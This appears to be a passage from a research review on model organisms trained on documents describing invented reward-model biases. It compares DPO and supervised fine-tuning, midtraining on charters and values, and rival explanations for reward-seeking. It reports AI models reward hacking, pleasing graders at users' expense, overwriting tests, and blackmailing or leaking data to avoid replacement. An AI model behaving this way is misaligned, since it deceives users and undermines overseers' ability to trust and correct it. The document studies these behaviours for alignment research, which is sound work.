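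When Blank and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers from the same data, they got less than half of this increase. Six other training methods that learn from a contrast between good and bad answers raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. Nobody had filtered these data to exclude a held-out behaviour, so imperfect filtering cannot explain why supervised fine-tuning produced a smaller increase. Imperfect filtering could still explain why exploitation in the replication fell below its starting level, since supervised fine-tuning in the OLMo experiment still raised the rate, though by less than DPO did.

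There is also some evidence about how the contrast helps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured whether each half of a DPO update, raising the probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one, moved a model towards the answers it would give at the end of training. For questions similar to those in the training data, raising the chosen answers contributed most of this movement. For questions from a different dataset, lowering the rejected answers contributed more later in training. The researchers suggest that this may contribute to DPO's advantage on unfamiliar questions. They used models with 1.7 and 2.8 billion parameters, far smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

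*Metis-SPECS* (2025), a study of models that reason about images and text, found a similar pattern. Models learned tasks in the training format fastest with supervised fine-tuning, but did better with DPO when the required format was different. Models trained with a combination of the two losses generalised best.

But DPO does not always work best. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) compared the methods on code infilling, where a model writes the missing part of a program and has to stop exactly where the existing code resumes. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen completions did as well as the best contrastive method, and DPO collapsed. A model can learn to avoid the mistakes in the rejected completions and still write completions that run on too long.

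The comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues is therefore better evidence about their own data than about the two methods in general. It also doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning contributed nothing in the original experiment. Marks and colleagues used a different model and followed the supervised stage with reinforcement learning, in which the model would have earned reward for its own answers. The replication has no run with that sequence, so we can't tell from it which stage produced the original result.

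### New biases in the prompt

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested biases that were not in the documents. They gave the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models prefer some feature, such as bullet points or certain words. They then asked a question about a different article and checked whether the answer had that feature.

Control versions of the article attributed the same kind of preference to someone other than a reward model, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. An article about bullet points might remind a model to use them regardless of who is supposed to like them. If the model uses them more often when a reward model is supposed to like them than in the control, the reminder alone can't explain the difference.

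The relevant result is how much this gap changes during training. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model at first uses bullet points in 32% of its answers when reward models are said to like them and in 30% when a reviewer is said to like them. After training, the rates are 45% and 32%. Both have risen, but the gap has grown by 11 percentage points, from 2 to 13, which suggests that the model has become more responsive to the preferences of reward models in particular.

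In the original model organism, which Marks and colleagues made from Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the gap grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama model it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals for the two kinds of attribution largely overlapped, so the Llama result is compatible with no effect.

This weakens the claim that the Llama model acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models. A model with that aim should respond to a newly reported preference, but the clearest change in the Llama model's behaviour was limited to biases it had encountered in thousands of documents. The Haiku model did respond to new information, which supports the idea that it acquired a broader aim, although the effect was modest at 11 points.

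A small effect in this test doesn't prove that the aim is absent. The user asked about a different article, so the model had to notice a passing remark about reward models and apply it to its own answer unprompted. It could also have doubted the article or recognised the setup as a test, which is why Højmark and colleagues avoid stating a grader's preference in the prompt. But the Haiku model could have had the same doubts and suspicions, and the gap still grew.

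The replication can't separate several possible causes of the difference between the two models. Only the Haiku model went through reinforcement learning, and the models also had different developers and different earlier training. It would be informative to run the test on a Llama model trained on the same documents that then received its rewards through reinforcement learning.

### Answers written under an instruction to seek reward

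The way the researchers produced the training answers makes the held-out result harder to interpret. The system prompt told the model to maximise the reward model's score, and the opening lines directed it to the Oxford study. Neither was limited to the 46 rewarded biases. The two answers written without these additions would usually score lowest, so in most pairs the preferred answer was probably written under the instruction and the rejected answer without it.

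DPO may therefore have taught the model to behave as though the instruction were always present. Such a model would exploit the held-out biases too, because the instruction covers them, even if the rewards for chocolate and decimal places had not taught it to please reward models in general.

Other experiments show that preference pairs can teach a model to follow an absent instruction, even when the answers don't visibly reflect it. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, took ordinary preference pairs and gave each one a score for how well it fitted a chosen system prompt s:

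score = [log P(y₊ | s) − log P(y₊)] − [log P(y₋ | s) − log P(y₋)]

P(y₊) is the probability a language model gives the chosen answer without the system prompt, and P(y₊ | s) is the probability it gives that answer with the prompt. The score is positive if adding the system prompt makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers kept only the pairs with the highest scores and trained another model on them. When the system prompt was an instruction to answer in Spanish, the trained model answered in Spanish, although the original dataset contained no Spanish.

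Each pair carries only a faint trace of the system prompt. A chosen answer might use a phrase that is very slightly more likely from a model about to switch to Spanish. Aden-Ali and colleagues argue that thousands of such traces add up when they favor the same behavior. They expect the selection to work less well on supervised fine-tuning data, which tends to be less varied. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirmed the effect with DPO for other system prompts, including one that tells the model to be extremely sycophantic. The selected pairs strengthened the intended trait more than randomly selected pairs did.

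Pairs like those in the replication should fit their system prompt unusually well, because Sheshadri and colleagues had the model write most of the chosen answers under that prompt, and an answer is on average more likely under the conditions that produced it than under others. Aden-Ali and colleagues had to search existing data for pairs that happened to favour a particular instruction.

The OLMo experiment by Blank and colleagues also supports this concern. In about half of the pairs, the chosen answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model gave in to users' objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Yet the researchers found no examples in the data of an assistant giving in to a mistaken objection, and the chosen answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected answers did.

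Training only on the pairs from these two models produced a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers won, the rate fell to 0.6%, from 12% before this training. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' own rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the results. DPO apparently passed on a difference between the two sources of answers that was not visible in any single pair.

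In the replication, the two sources were the same model with and without an instruction to seek reward, and they presumably differed a great deal in how readily they exploited the held-out biases. By analogy, DPO could have passed on this difference even if the filter had removed every conversation about those biases. The analogy is limited because the OLMo experiment involved separate models and a different behaviour. Also, the selection method of Aden-Ali and colleagues worked on another dataset but made little difference on the data from the two Qwen models, where Blank and colleagues found that the selected pairs raised the rate by less than three percentage points more than a random set did.

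The documents would still matter if this explanation were correct. An instruction to maximise a reward model's score doesn't mention chocolate, and the opening lines refer to the Oxford study without listing its findings. To exploit a held-out bias, the model would therefore have to use what it had read about that bias. But it would be less certain where the aim came from. The experiment may show that DPO can make a reward-seeking instruction permanent and that a model with this instruction applies its knowledge of biases widely, rather than that a model develops the aim by itself after being rewarded for exploiting a few of them.

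A cleaner version of the experiment would leave out the instruction. The researchers could sample many answers from the model after training it on the documents, reward the few that happened to exploit a rewarded bias, and pair them with answers to the same question that did not. Rare biases would require many samples. For example, a model that seldom puts chocolate in fondue would have to write many recipes to produce a few that include it. The original experiment has the same problem, because its supervised stage also used answers written under a system prompt.

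## The same design with other rules and values

The experiment with invented biases could be a special case. Models may already link reward models with their own training, and Sheshadri and colleagues generated most of the high-scoring answers with an instruction to seek reward. If documents generally make the effects of training on some of the items they describe spread to the others, this should also happen with subjects unrelated to reward.

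Several groups tested this in 2026, mostly in the hope of making models behave better. Developers can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation, so they would like to describe it fully in documents, demonstrate part of it, and have the model work out the rest. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) gives this as one reason for training on documents about the constitution in which Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave, and cites the original reward-model experiment as a precedent. Training on such documents and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. But in the paper's document experiments, the model usually received only general chat training afterwards. The drop is therefore evidence that documents can change behaviour directly, but little evidence about whether training on a few traits brings out the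 others.

### Two explanations for a taste in cheese

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used fine-tuning data that fits more than one explanation. In sample conversations, an assistant says it prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. The assistant might value things that most people can afford, or things associated with America, or it might just like those cheeses.

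The researchers wrote two descriptions of the assistant's values, one for each of the first two explanations, and generated a set of documents from each. They trained one copy of the pretrained model Llama 3.1-8B on each set, then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability documents then preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the other copy expressed more pro-American views on economic and cultural questions, although the cheese conversations covered none of these subjects.

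Li and colleagues also trained copies on the documents and general chat data, without the cheese conversations. These copies showed the intended values less than the copies trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and calculated how much the two kinds of training add to each other:

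interaction = T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Here T measures how strongly a model shows the value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with neither kind of training picks the affordable item 50% of the time. Cheese conversations alone raise this to 52%, documents alone to 60%, and both together to 75%. The interaction is 75 − 52 − 60 + 50, or 13 percentage points. It would be zero if the two effects added up.

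For Llama, the interaction was 0.16 with the pro-American documents and −0.04 with the affordability documents, which is compatible with zero. Across six models and two values, six of the twelve interactions were clearly positive, one was borderline and five were indistinguishable from zero. Three of the models trained on the pro-American documents expressed stronger pro-American views without the cheese conversations than with them. Baines and colleagues had only one training run per condition, compared with four in the original, and had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring. Even so, the result seems to depend a good deal on the model and the value.

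Li and colleagues found larger effects in a more practical test. In it, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The documents explained why an AI should not put its own survival first, and the fine-tuning consisted of single-turn conversations. Together, the documents and fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning without the documents, on answers that included written reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Baines and colleagues tested the released models and measured similar final rates, 3% and 11%.

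Documents can also limit how far a behaviour spreads. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AIs misbehave only in a "quarantine" context, marked by a newly invented token. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, with the token in the system prompt. When tested without the token, it gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but no such documents. Documents about other kinds of misconduct, such as deception, also reduced the dangerous advice. But the method did not work reliably on related models with 30 and 550 billion parameters.

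Other results are similarly mixed. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026), in *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits*, found that midtraining improved most, but not all, of the traits they measured. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effect shrank as the tests became less similar to the training data.

### Five clauses demonstrated, two only described

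Baines and colleagues also built a test that is closer to the one with held-out biases. In their invented world, AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews according to a charter. Three clauses determine whether a crew qualifies:

- its skill is at least equal to the difficulty of the voyage
- it has completed fewer than three voyages that week
- it has any specialty that the voyage requires

The clerk uses four more clauses to choose among the qualified crews. The voyage goes to the crew with the fewest voyages that year. If crews tie, the clerk compares the days since their last assignment, then their deferrals that quarter, then their rank in a registry. Price appears nowhere in the charter, so a clerk who follows it often passes over the cheapest crew.

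The midtraining documents covered all seven clauses. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples of clerks following the charter. A model could get every example right without knowing two of the clauses, the weekly limit and the comparison of deferrals. For comparison, the researchers gave the same fine-tuning to other copies of the model that had been midtrained on unrelated text.

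All the copies learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without the charter documents. On the two held-out clauses the documents made a difference:

| Model | Followed held-out clauses after unrelated text | Followed held-out clauses after charter documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |

The copies that had never read the charter presumably chose the right crew by luck or for some other reason, since there were only a few crews to choose from. GLM-4.5-Air improved substantially, but it still got almost half of these cases wrong after reading about the clauses in thousands of documents.

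### Demonstrations inside the documents

About half of the charter documents contained worked examples. One such document is a memo that gives the records of four crews, works through the ties and names the crew that should have received the voyage. The other half described the practice and its purpose without working through a case to a decision. Training on both kinds therefore gives a model demonstrations of every clause, although none of them is a conversation.

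To find out how much these demonstrations mattered, Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples of the two held-out clauses with the same amount of descriptive text. Midtraining then helped less, but it is unclear how much less. They write that the benefit was "reduced by a factor of 0.73" for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B, which could mean the share lost or the share kept. If it means the share lost, compliance with the held-out clauses would be about 28% for GLM-4.5-Air and 33% for Gemma. If it means the share kept, compliance would be about 44% and 30%.

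In a further experiment, the researchers removed the worked examples of all seven clauses from the documents for Gemma 3 12B. They then fine-tuned the model on examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew, and tested it on cases where the two differed.

| Midtraining of Gemma 3 12B | Chose the charter's crew |
|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 22% |
| Charter documents with worked examples | 65% |
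| Charter documents without worked examples | 37% |

Documents without worked examples had about a third of the usual effect on cases that depended on the five clauses relevant in fine-tuning. Neither set of documents helped this model much with the two held-out clauses.

The documents worked best when they included demonstrations. This is a serious limitation for developers, who turn to documents partly because they can't demonstrate some of the behaviour they want.

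### A rival motive in 2% of the examples

The fine-tuning examples are ambiguous in the same way as the cheese conversations when the charter's choice is also the cheapest, because a clerk who cares only about profit would give the same answers as one who follows the charter. After 8,192 such examples, GLM-4.5-Air chose the charter's crew in 90% of the test cases if it had read about the charter, and the cheapest crew in 92% if it had read about clerks who maximise profit.

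Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the clerk violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. (The paper gives the amount of conflicting text as 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens in different places, so the number of examples is the safer measure.) The model that had read about the charter followed it in only 13% of the test cases. With about five times as much training on charter text, it still followed the charter in only 17%.

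The control model, which was midtrained on unrelated text, chose the charter's crew 37% of the time when all the examples were ambiguous and 5% of the time when 2% of them favoured profit. Midtraining on text about the charter therefore raised this rate by 53 percentage points in the first case and by 8 in the second.

The effect was weaker in the other direction. Baines and colleagues write that fine-tuning with 2% charter-following examples made the profit-seeking model follow the charter, but their full results show that it still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's crew (46% to 38%). The control model chose the charter's crew 77% of the time after the same fine-tuning, so the documents about profit still had considerable influence.

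So few examples may matter so much because the other 98% contain no information about which motive is right. Every example that does favours profit, so training a model to fit all the data should push it away from the charter. This can't be the whole explanation, because the documents' influence also weakened when 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous.

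The change did not show in conversation. The two models that had read about the charter knew its clauses equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit, but one followed the charter in 90% of the assignments and the other in 13%.

The method that Li and colleagues used for the email agent was somewhat more robust in a similar test. Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the fine-tuning answers for Qwen2.5-32B with answers that contradicted the documents. The rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% in a model with the same fine-tuning but no documents. When they replaced 20% of the answers, the rate reached 67%, about the same as before any of this training.

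### Reinforcement learning on the same task

Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the ambiguous assignments. They needed a model that could reason in writing, so they midtrained the pretrained version of Gemma 4 26B-A4B and added the resulting weight changes to the public chat version.

After supervised fine-tuning, this model chose the charter's crew in 40% of the test cases, compared with 20% for the control, according to the full table of results. The paper's text gives a 34% improvement, which doesn't match the table. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 percentage points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew.

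When the model reasoned before answering, the documents had a moderate effect before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterwards. The model often used the charter in its reasoning to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have learned from the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the clauses or was ignoring them.

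The difference may arise because reinforcement learning builds on what a model already does. The chat version of Gemma tended to favor the cheapest crew before reinforcement learning, even after training on the charter documents. A preference for cheap crews earns full reward on ambiguous assignments, so the reward would not discourage it.

### Described rules that faded during fine-tuning

Baines and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on "Python 4", an invented version of the programming language. The documents described all its rules. Fine-tuning then demonstrated four of them, such as ending every line with two semicolons, and left out four others, such as writing the operator `and` as `AND`. They tested the held-out rules with problems that each called for one of them.

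| Model | Used held-out rules before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | 68% | 50% |

Models that had not read about Python 4 used these rules at most about 1% of the time, so the documents clearly had a lasting effect. But fine-tuning on some of the rules made the models that had read the documents use the other rules less. The interaction for GLM-4.5-Air after 1,024 examples, calculated with the formula from the cheese experiment, is about −25 percentage points.

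This may help explain why supervised fine-tuning reduced exploitation of the held-out biases. Sheshadri and colleagues suspected that their filter had missed some counterexamples. The Python 4 demonstrations could not have included any for `AND`, because Python 4 gives a warning when a program uses lowercase `and`, and only solutions that ran without warnings were kept. Yet GLM-4.5-Air's use of `AND` fell from 65% to 22%. The general chat data, a tenth of the training set, may have included some ordinary Python, but it seems likely that supervised fine-tuning can weaken a described behaviour just by repeatedly demonstrating others.

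Reinforcement learning did better here than with the charter. In a separate run with Gemma 4 31B, use of the held-out rules rose from a low level during training but levelled off at around 20%, while use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%.

### Why the biases may have spread more easily

The spread to held-out biases in the replication looks stronger than the spread to held-out clauses or rules, but the designs differ in several ways.

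| | Reward-model biases | Charter | Python 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded or demonstrated | 46 biases | 5 clauses | 4 rules |
| Tested but only described | 5 biases | 2 clauses | 4 rules |
| What unites the items | Reward models supposedly favour them all | Clerks must apply the whole charter | They belong to one language |
| Demonstrations in the documents | Not known | In about half | Code samples |
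| Main training method | DPO | Supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Effect of this training on held-out items | Strong rise | Unclear | Fall |

The effect on the charter is unclear because the published comparison is between models trained on different documents and then fine-tuned in the same way. Sheshadri and colleagues instead compared one model before and after DPO, and they report no model that went through DPO without training on the documents. Neither comparison is enough to calculate an interaction between the document training and the fine-tuning.

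No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so any explanation of the stronger spread is an inference. One possible explanation is the number of items. A model can easily learn five clauses separately, but with 46 unrelated habits it may be simpler to learn to do whatever reward models are said to like. This argument is weaker if a few common biases supplied most of the reward.

The connection between the items may also matter. Li and colleagues compared a description of only five rules with one that also explained the reasons for them. Qwen2.5-32B twisted its own rules to justify harm 20% of the time with the rules alone and 2% with the explanations, while an equally long description with more detailed rules reduced the rate to 12%. The documents about biases give one simple reason for every odd habit, that it raises the score. But the charter documents also had a unifying purpose,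 because their writers were told to show that a clerk's main aim is to apply the charter exactly.

The charter is also harder to follow. A model can put chocolate in a soup without considering any other bias, but the clause about deferrals matters only when crews tie on two earlier comparisons. So some failures on held-out clauses may be mistakes in applying the procedure.

If the documents about biases include sample answers, such as a recipe with chocolate in it, the results on worked examples suggest that the samples helped considerably. The model would then have seen the held-out biases demonstrated, though never in a conversation or for reward.

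The training method probably matters, since supervised fine-tuning reduced the held-out behaviour in both the replication and Python 4. Running DPO on the charter would help test this. The instruction to seek reward that helped produce the replication's chosen answers may also have contributed. The charter examples came from scripts, so they carried no trace of such an instruction. Generalisation hardly changed when Baines and colleagues included stock phrases in the answers to present the clerk as acting under the charter. But a stock phrase may be a much weaker signal than thousands of pairs contrasting answers written with and without an instruction.

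The reward-model experiment had no equivalent of the 164 conflicting examples, because an answer could never earn a higher reward by leaving chocolate out of a soup. Ordinary raters would often prefer the soup without chocolate, and the charter results suggest that even a small share of such judgments could undo much of what the model had learned from the documents.

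## Explanations for the exploitation of unrewarded biases

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude from the rise on held-out biases that their model has internalised an aim, namely to please reward models. The argument has three steps:

1. The behaviours have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models favour them.
2. Training the model to show some of these behaviours made it show others more often.
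3. So the model has learned to do whatever it believes reward models favour.

This infers a common cause, and a simple formula shows how much a test on held-out biases can reveal about it. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model exploits bias i when it has the chance, and suppose that

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = hᵢ + c

Here hᵢ is the strength of a habit specific to bias i, and c is a tendency that affects the exploitation of all the biases equally. Rewarding the model for exploiting the chocolate bias can raise both the chocolate habit and c, but only the change in c can affect how much the model exploits a held-out bias.

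Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raises exploitation of a rewarded bias from 10% to 80% and of a held-out bias from 10% to 40%. The log-odds of exploitation then rise by 3.58 for the rewarded bias and by 1.79 for the held-out one. The shared tendency, c, accounts for half of the rise for the rewarded bias, and a separate habit accounts for the rest. This tendency could be an aim of pleasing reward models or anything else that connects the behaviours, since either would raise them all together.

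### Weak points in the argument

The behaviours do have other things in common. Many of them, for example, add unrequested remarks to an answer. The original Haiku model's held-out biases included telling users to call 911 in answers about the law, and its rewarded biases included urging users to vote in answers about politics. When researchers at Anthropic asked the model for the top law schools and sampled 50 endings to its answer, it told the user to call 911 in 42% of them and to vote in 56%. Both remarks came after the list of schools, with openings such as "Remember" and "By the way".

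The reward for reminders to vote had probably taught the model to end with civic advice, which made it easier to add advice about 911, although the model still had to get the idea of calling 911 from the documents. Penalties are harder to explain this way because a habit of adding remarks would not lead a model to leave out advice to see a doctor. Increased exploitation of a held-out penalty would therefore be stronger evidence of a common aim than increased exploitation of a bias toward another closing remark.

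The rise on the held-out biases is fairly secure in itself, although it may not depend entirely on the documents.

The conclusion is the least supported part, because the documents connect the biases in several ways. The biases all appear in the same invented Oxford study, and the documents probably present them as habits of AI models as well as preferences of reward models. Rewarding some of the behaviours might strengthen a tendency to do what Thompson et al. lists, regardless of why it is listed.

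Documents can link behaviours even when only one of them helps to earn reward. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Jose and Stastny trained models on documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical stances. They then used reinforcement learning on coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. The models that learned to cheat also showed the stances. An ethical stance doesn't help a program pass its tests, so rewarding the cheating had apparently also strengthened the stances that the documents linked with it.

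The method failed when the documents had to override an association the model already had. Models that learn to cheat on tests often start to misbehave in unrelated ways, and Jose and Stastny tried to prevent this with about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct came to approve of reward hacking, including its own. But after reinforcement learning, its average misbehaviour score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents.

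A model's answers about a claim can therefore be a poor guide to how the claim will affect its later training. The invented biases were a favourable case because the documents had no earlier association to override.

### What counts as reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking, or acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, as a matter of degree. The grader can be part of training, a judge in an evaluation, or a system that monitors a model after release. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a certain kind of task. For example, a model might try to satisfy users in ordinary chat but reason about graders when a coding task resembles its training.

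The model may value a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Both count as reward-seeking, because in both cases the model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader.

A model can engage in reward hacking without seeking reward in this sense. Putting chocolate in hummus is reward hacking if it raises the score, whatever led the model to do it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained by reinforcement learning circled to hit targets for points and never finished the race, although it had no concept of a grader. A coding model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped may likewise have learned one narrow trick. Conversely, a reward-seeking model does honest work whenever it believes honest work scores best.

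A model may praise a bad poem out of habit, to please the poet, or because it believes that raters give higher marks for praise. Only the last is reward-seeking. The difference shows when the user's wishes conflict with what the grader rewards. If a user hates chocolate, a model trying to please them will leave it out of the soup, even if it believes the grader rewards chocolate. Sheshadri and colleagues call their model's behaviour "reward model sycophancy", which means pleasing the grader at the user's expense.

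Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that high reward does not by itself make a model care about reward. On this account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, in a room with blue walls. The reward strengthens its ability to recognise rubbish and pick it up. There is no more reason to expect it to develop thoughts about reward than about blue walls, because neither guided its actions.

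In the same way, reward for writing "31.0 days" strengthens whatever made the model write the extra decimal place. That may have been a memory of the Oxford study, or just a slight tendency to write numbers that way.

Turner noted in 2022 that the analysis did not cover pretrained language models. In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner accepts that this matters, because language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it. Turner suggests that one could produce a model that cares about reward by telling a model to maximise reward, collecting its answers, and training on them, perhaps without the instruction. Sheshadri and colleagues produced most of their chosen answers in much this way.

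Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce what the essays call a reward optimiser, a model that would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The replication is not a counterexample, because its training answers came from a model that was following instructions and it never gave the trained model that choice. Højmark and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a model that omits medical advice because it expects a better score is reward-seeking, even if it would never tamper with the score.

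A reader's comment on the later essay suggests an intermediate possibility. Models such as OpenAI's o3 may aim to solve the task, but by a standard closer to what earns reward than to what people intended.

### Four other explanations

An alternative explanation is that the model learned 46 separate habits and picked up the held-out behaviours by accident. Examples of those behaviours may have slipped through the filter, or some rewarded habits may also have fit the test questions. If so, exploitation should rise only for held-out biases that leaked through the filter or resemble rewarded ones, and it should rise less with a stricter filter.

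The supervised fine-tuning result suggests that leaked examples were not the main cause. If the chosen answers had contained many such examples, a model trained to copy those answers should have exploited the held-out biases more, but it exploited them less. Faint traces of the instruction to seek reward could still have leaked through the pairs, in which case the model would have learned something closer to reward-seeking than to separate habits.

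Salience is the tendency of a model to bring up a subject after training on many documents about it. It doesn't require the model to have any aim, so its effect should be just as strong when the documents attribute the preference to someone other than a reward model.

The penalties are a good test of the salience explanation. A model that has read a great deal about the scientific names of plants should use them more often if salience drives its behavior, and less often if it is trying to avoid the penalty. Salience does not easily explain why exploitation rose further during DPO, when the model read no new documents, unless DPO strengthened a general tendency to draw on the earlier ones.

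Another possibility is that the model imitates the AI systems described in the documents. Because of this possibility, Højmark and colleagues checked by hand every description their documents were based on. They kept the text focused on what graders and other parties prefer, whereas the corpus on 52 biases apparently also includes claims about AI systems. On this explanation, DPO taught the model that it was the kind of assistant described in the documents, so it adopted that assistant's other habits too.

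The model's account of itself fits this explanation fairly well. It attributed its habit of giving odds to biased reward models, denied having explicit rules, and described patterns that came from its training data. A model shaped by biased training would describe itself this way, and the account includes nothing about trying to get a high score. But the model was probably repeating what it had read, so this is weak evidence about what caused its behaviour.

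Finally, the model might be trying to serve users. Reward models learn from people's judgments, so a model could reasonably infer that people probably like chocolate if reward models favour it. Inferring that one party shares another's preferences is called belief transfer, and Højmark and colleagues saw models do it in their early experiments.

The model seems unlikely to have inferred that users want the features the biases describe. The description of the chocolate bias includes the words "even when this is completely inappropriate", and the trained model told a user that the biases "do not reflect actual human preferences". A model that accepted this would have no reason to think that someone vomiting blood wants an answer that doesn't suggest seeing a doctor. It might still infer that users want milder features, such as a compare-and-contrast list.

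### Models that read about a Claude that hacks

The best direct evidence for imitation comes from Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents that discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of it. One set described a Claude that wants above all to maximise its reward and hacks whenever it can, and the other a Claude that wants above all to do what the user intends and never hacks.

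The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited them to cut corners, such as writing a highly persuasive review of a phone. A review counted as reward hacking if, for example, it played down reported faults. The prompts included several examples of good behaviour and a statement that the models' written reasoning was hidden from oversight. The table shows the results for a Haiku model and for XL, one of a series of internal models.

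| Model and measure | Before the documents | After reading about a Claude that hacks | After reading about a Claude that never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, reasoning about getting reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| XL, reasoning about getting reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |

Two models in the series did not fit the pattern. The L model did not hack more after training on documents about a Claude that hacks, and the researchers don't know why. The S model did not hack less after training on documents about a Claude that never hacks, possibly because 10–15% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent anyway.

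Hu and colleagues then gave the Haiku models a minimal form of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct answer format. Afterwards, the model trained on documents about a Claude that hacks was also more deceptive and more likely to agree with users' political views. In coding tasks with a known loophole in the grading code, it tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set of documents. It succeeded in 0.03% of cases, and no other model ever did.

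Ordinary post-training removed the worst of these effects. Supervised fine-tuning on conversations and, separately, reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers each reduced attempts to overwrite tests to about zero. Both also removed the extra deception, apart from a small rise in deceptive reasoning, from 0.1% to 1.5%, after one version of the reinforcement learning. Slight increases in milder reward hacking remained, though some may be due to chance. Training on documents about a Claude that never hacks still reduced hacking after reinforcement learning, but not after supervised fine-tuning.

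These models began to behave as the documents said Claude behaves, without being rewarded for it. This is good evidence that imitation is possible, but the documents also described how to maximise reward. One set presented hacking as the most efficient way, and the other presented following the user's intent as the most efficient way. A reward-seeking model would therefore have changed in the same directions. The models may have come to seek reward by imitating a reward-seeker, in which case both explanations would be true.

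The effects were also small, about three percentage points for Haiku. A follow-up experiment is closer to the one with invented biases. Hu and colleagues started with models that rarely reasoned about reward after supervised fine-tuning, and trained them in a setting that rewarded both proper solutions and hacks. All of them hacked more afterwards, but those that had earlier been trained on text about a Claude that hacks reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

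Documents can influence what a model learns from later reward, even when their effect is hard to see beforehand. Imitation could work the same way in the bias experiment, with DPO bringing out a character that the documents described.

### Cases where the explanations disagree

All five explanations can account for the model adding chocolate in response to an ordinary request for a soup recipe. They differ more in unusual cases, such as when the model reads that a mathematician likes a certain feature or that developers have corrected one of the biases, or when the user forbids the feature.

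| Explanation | A mathematician likes the feature | Developers have corrected the bias | The user forbids the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Little effect | Exploitation stops | Depends on what the model expects the grader to reward |
| Separate habits and leakage | Little effect | Exploitation continues | Exploitation continues if the habit is strong enough |
| Salience | Same rise as for a reward model | Exploitation continues | The feature may still slip in |
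| Imitation | Little effect | Depends on whether AI systems reportedly dropped the habit | Depends on how AI systems reportedly treat such requests |
| Serving users | A rise, if the model thinks users share the taste | Exploitation stops, if the correction shows that people never wanted the feature | Exploitation stops |

Sheshadri and colleagues report results only for the mathematician and similar figures, with preferences stated in the prompt. The gap in favour of reward models grew clearly only in Haiku, so salience alone could still explain the Llama result but not the Haiku one. Imitation doesn't easily explain the Haiku result either, if the articles in the prompt described only what reward models prefer and not what AI systems do.

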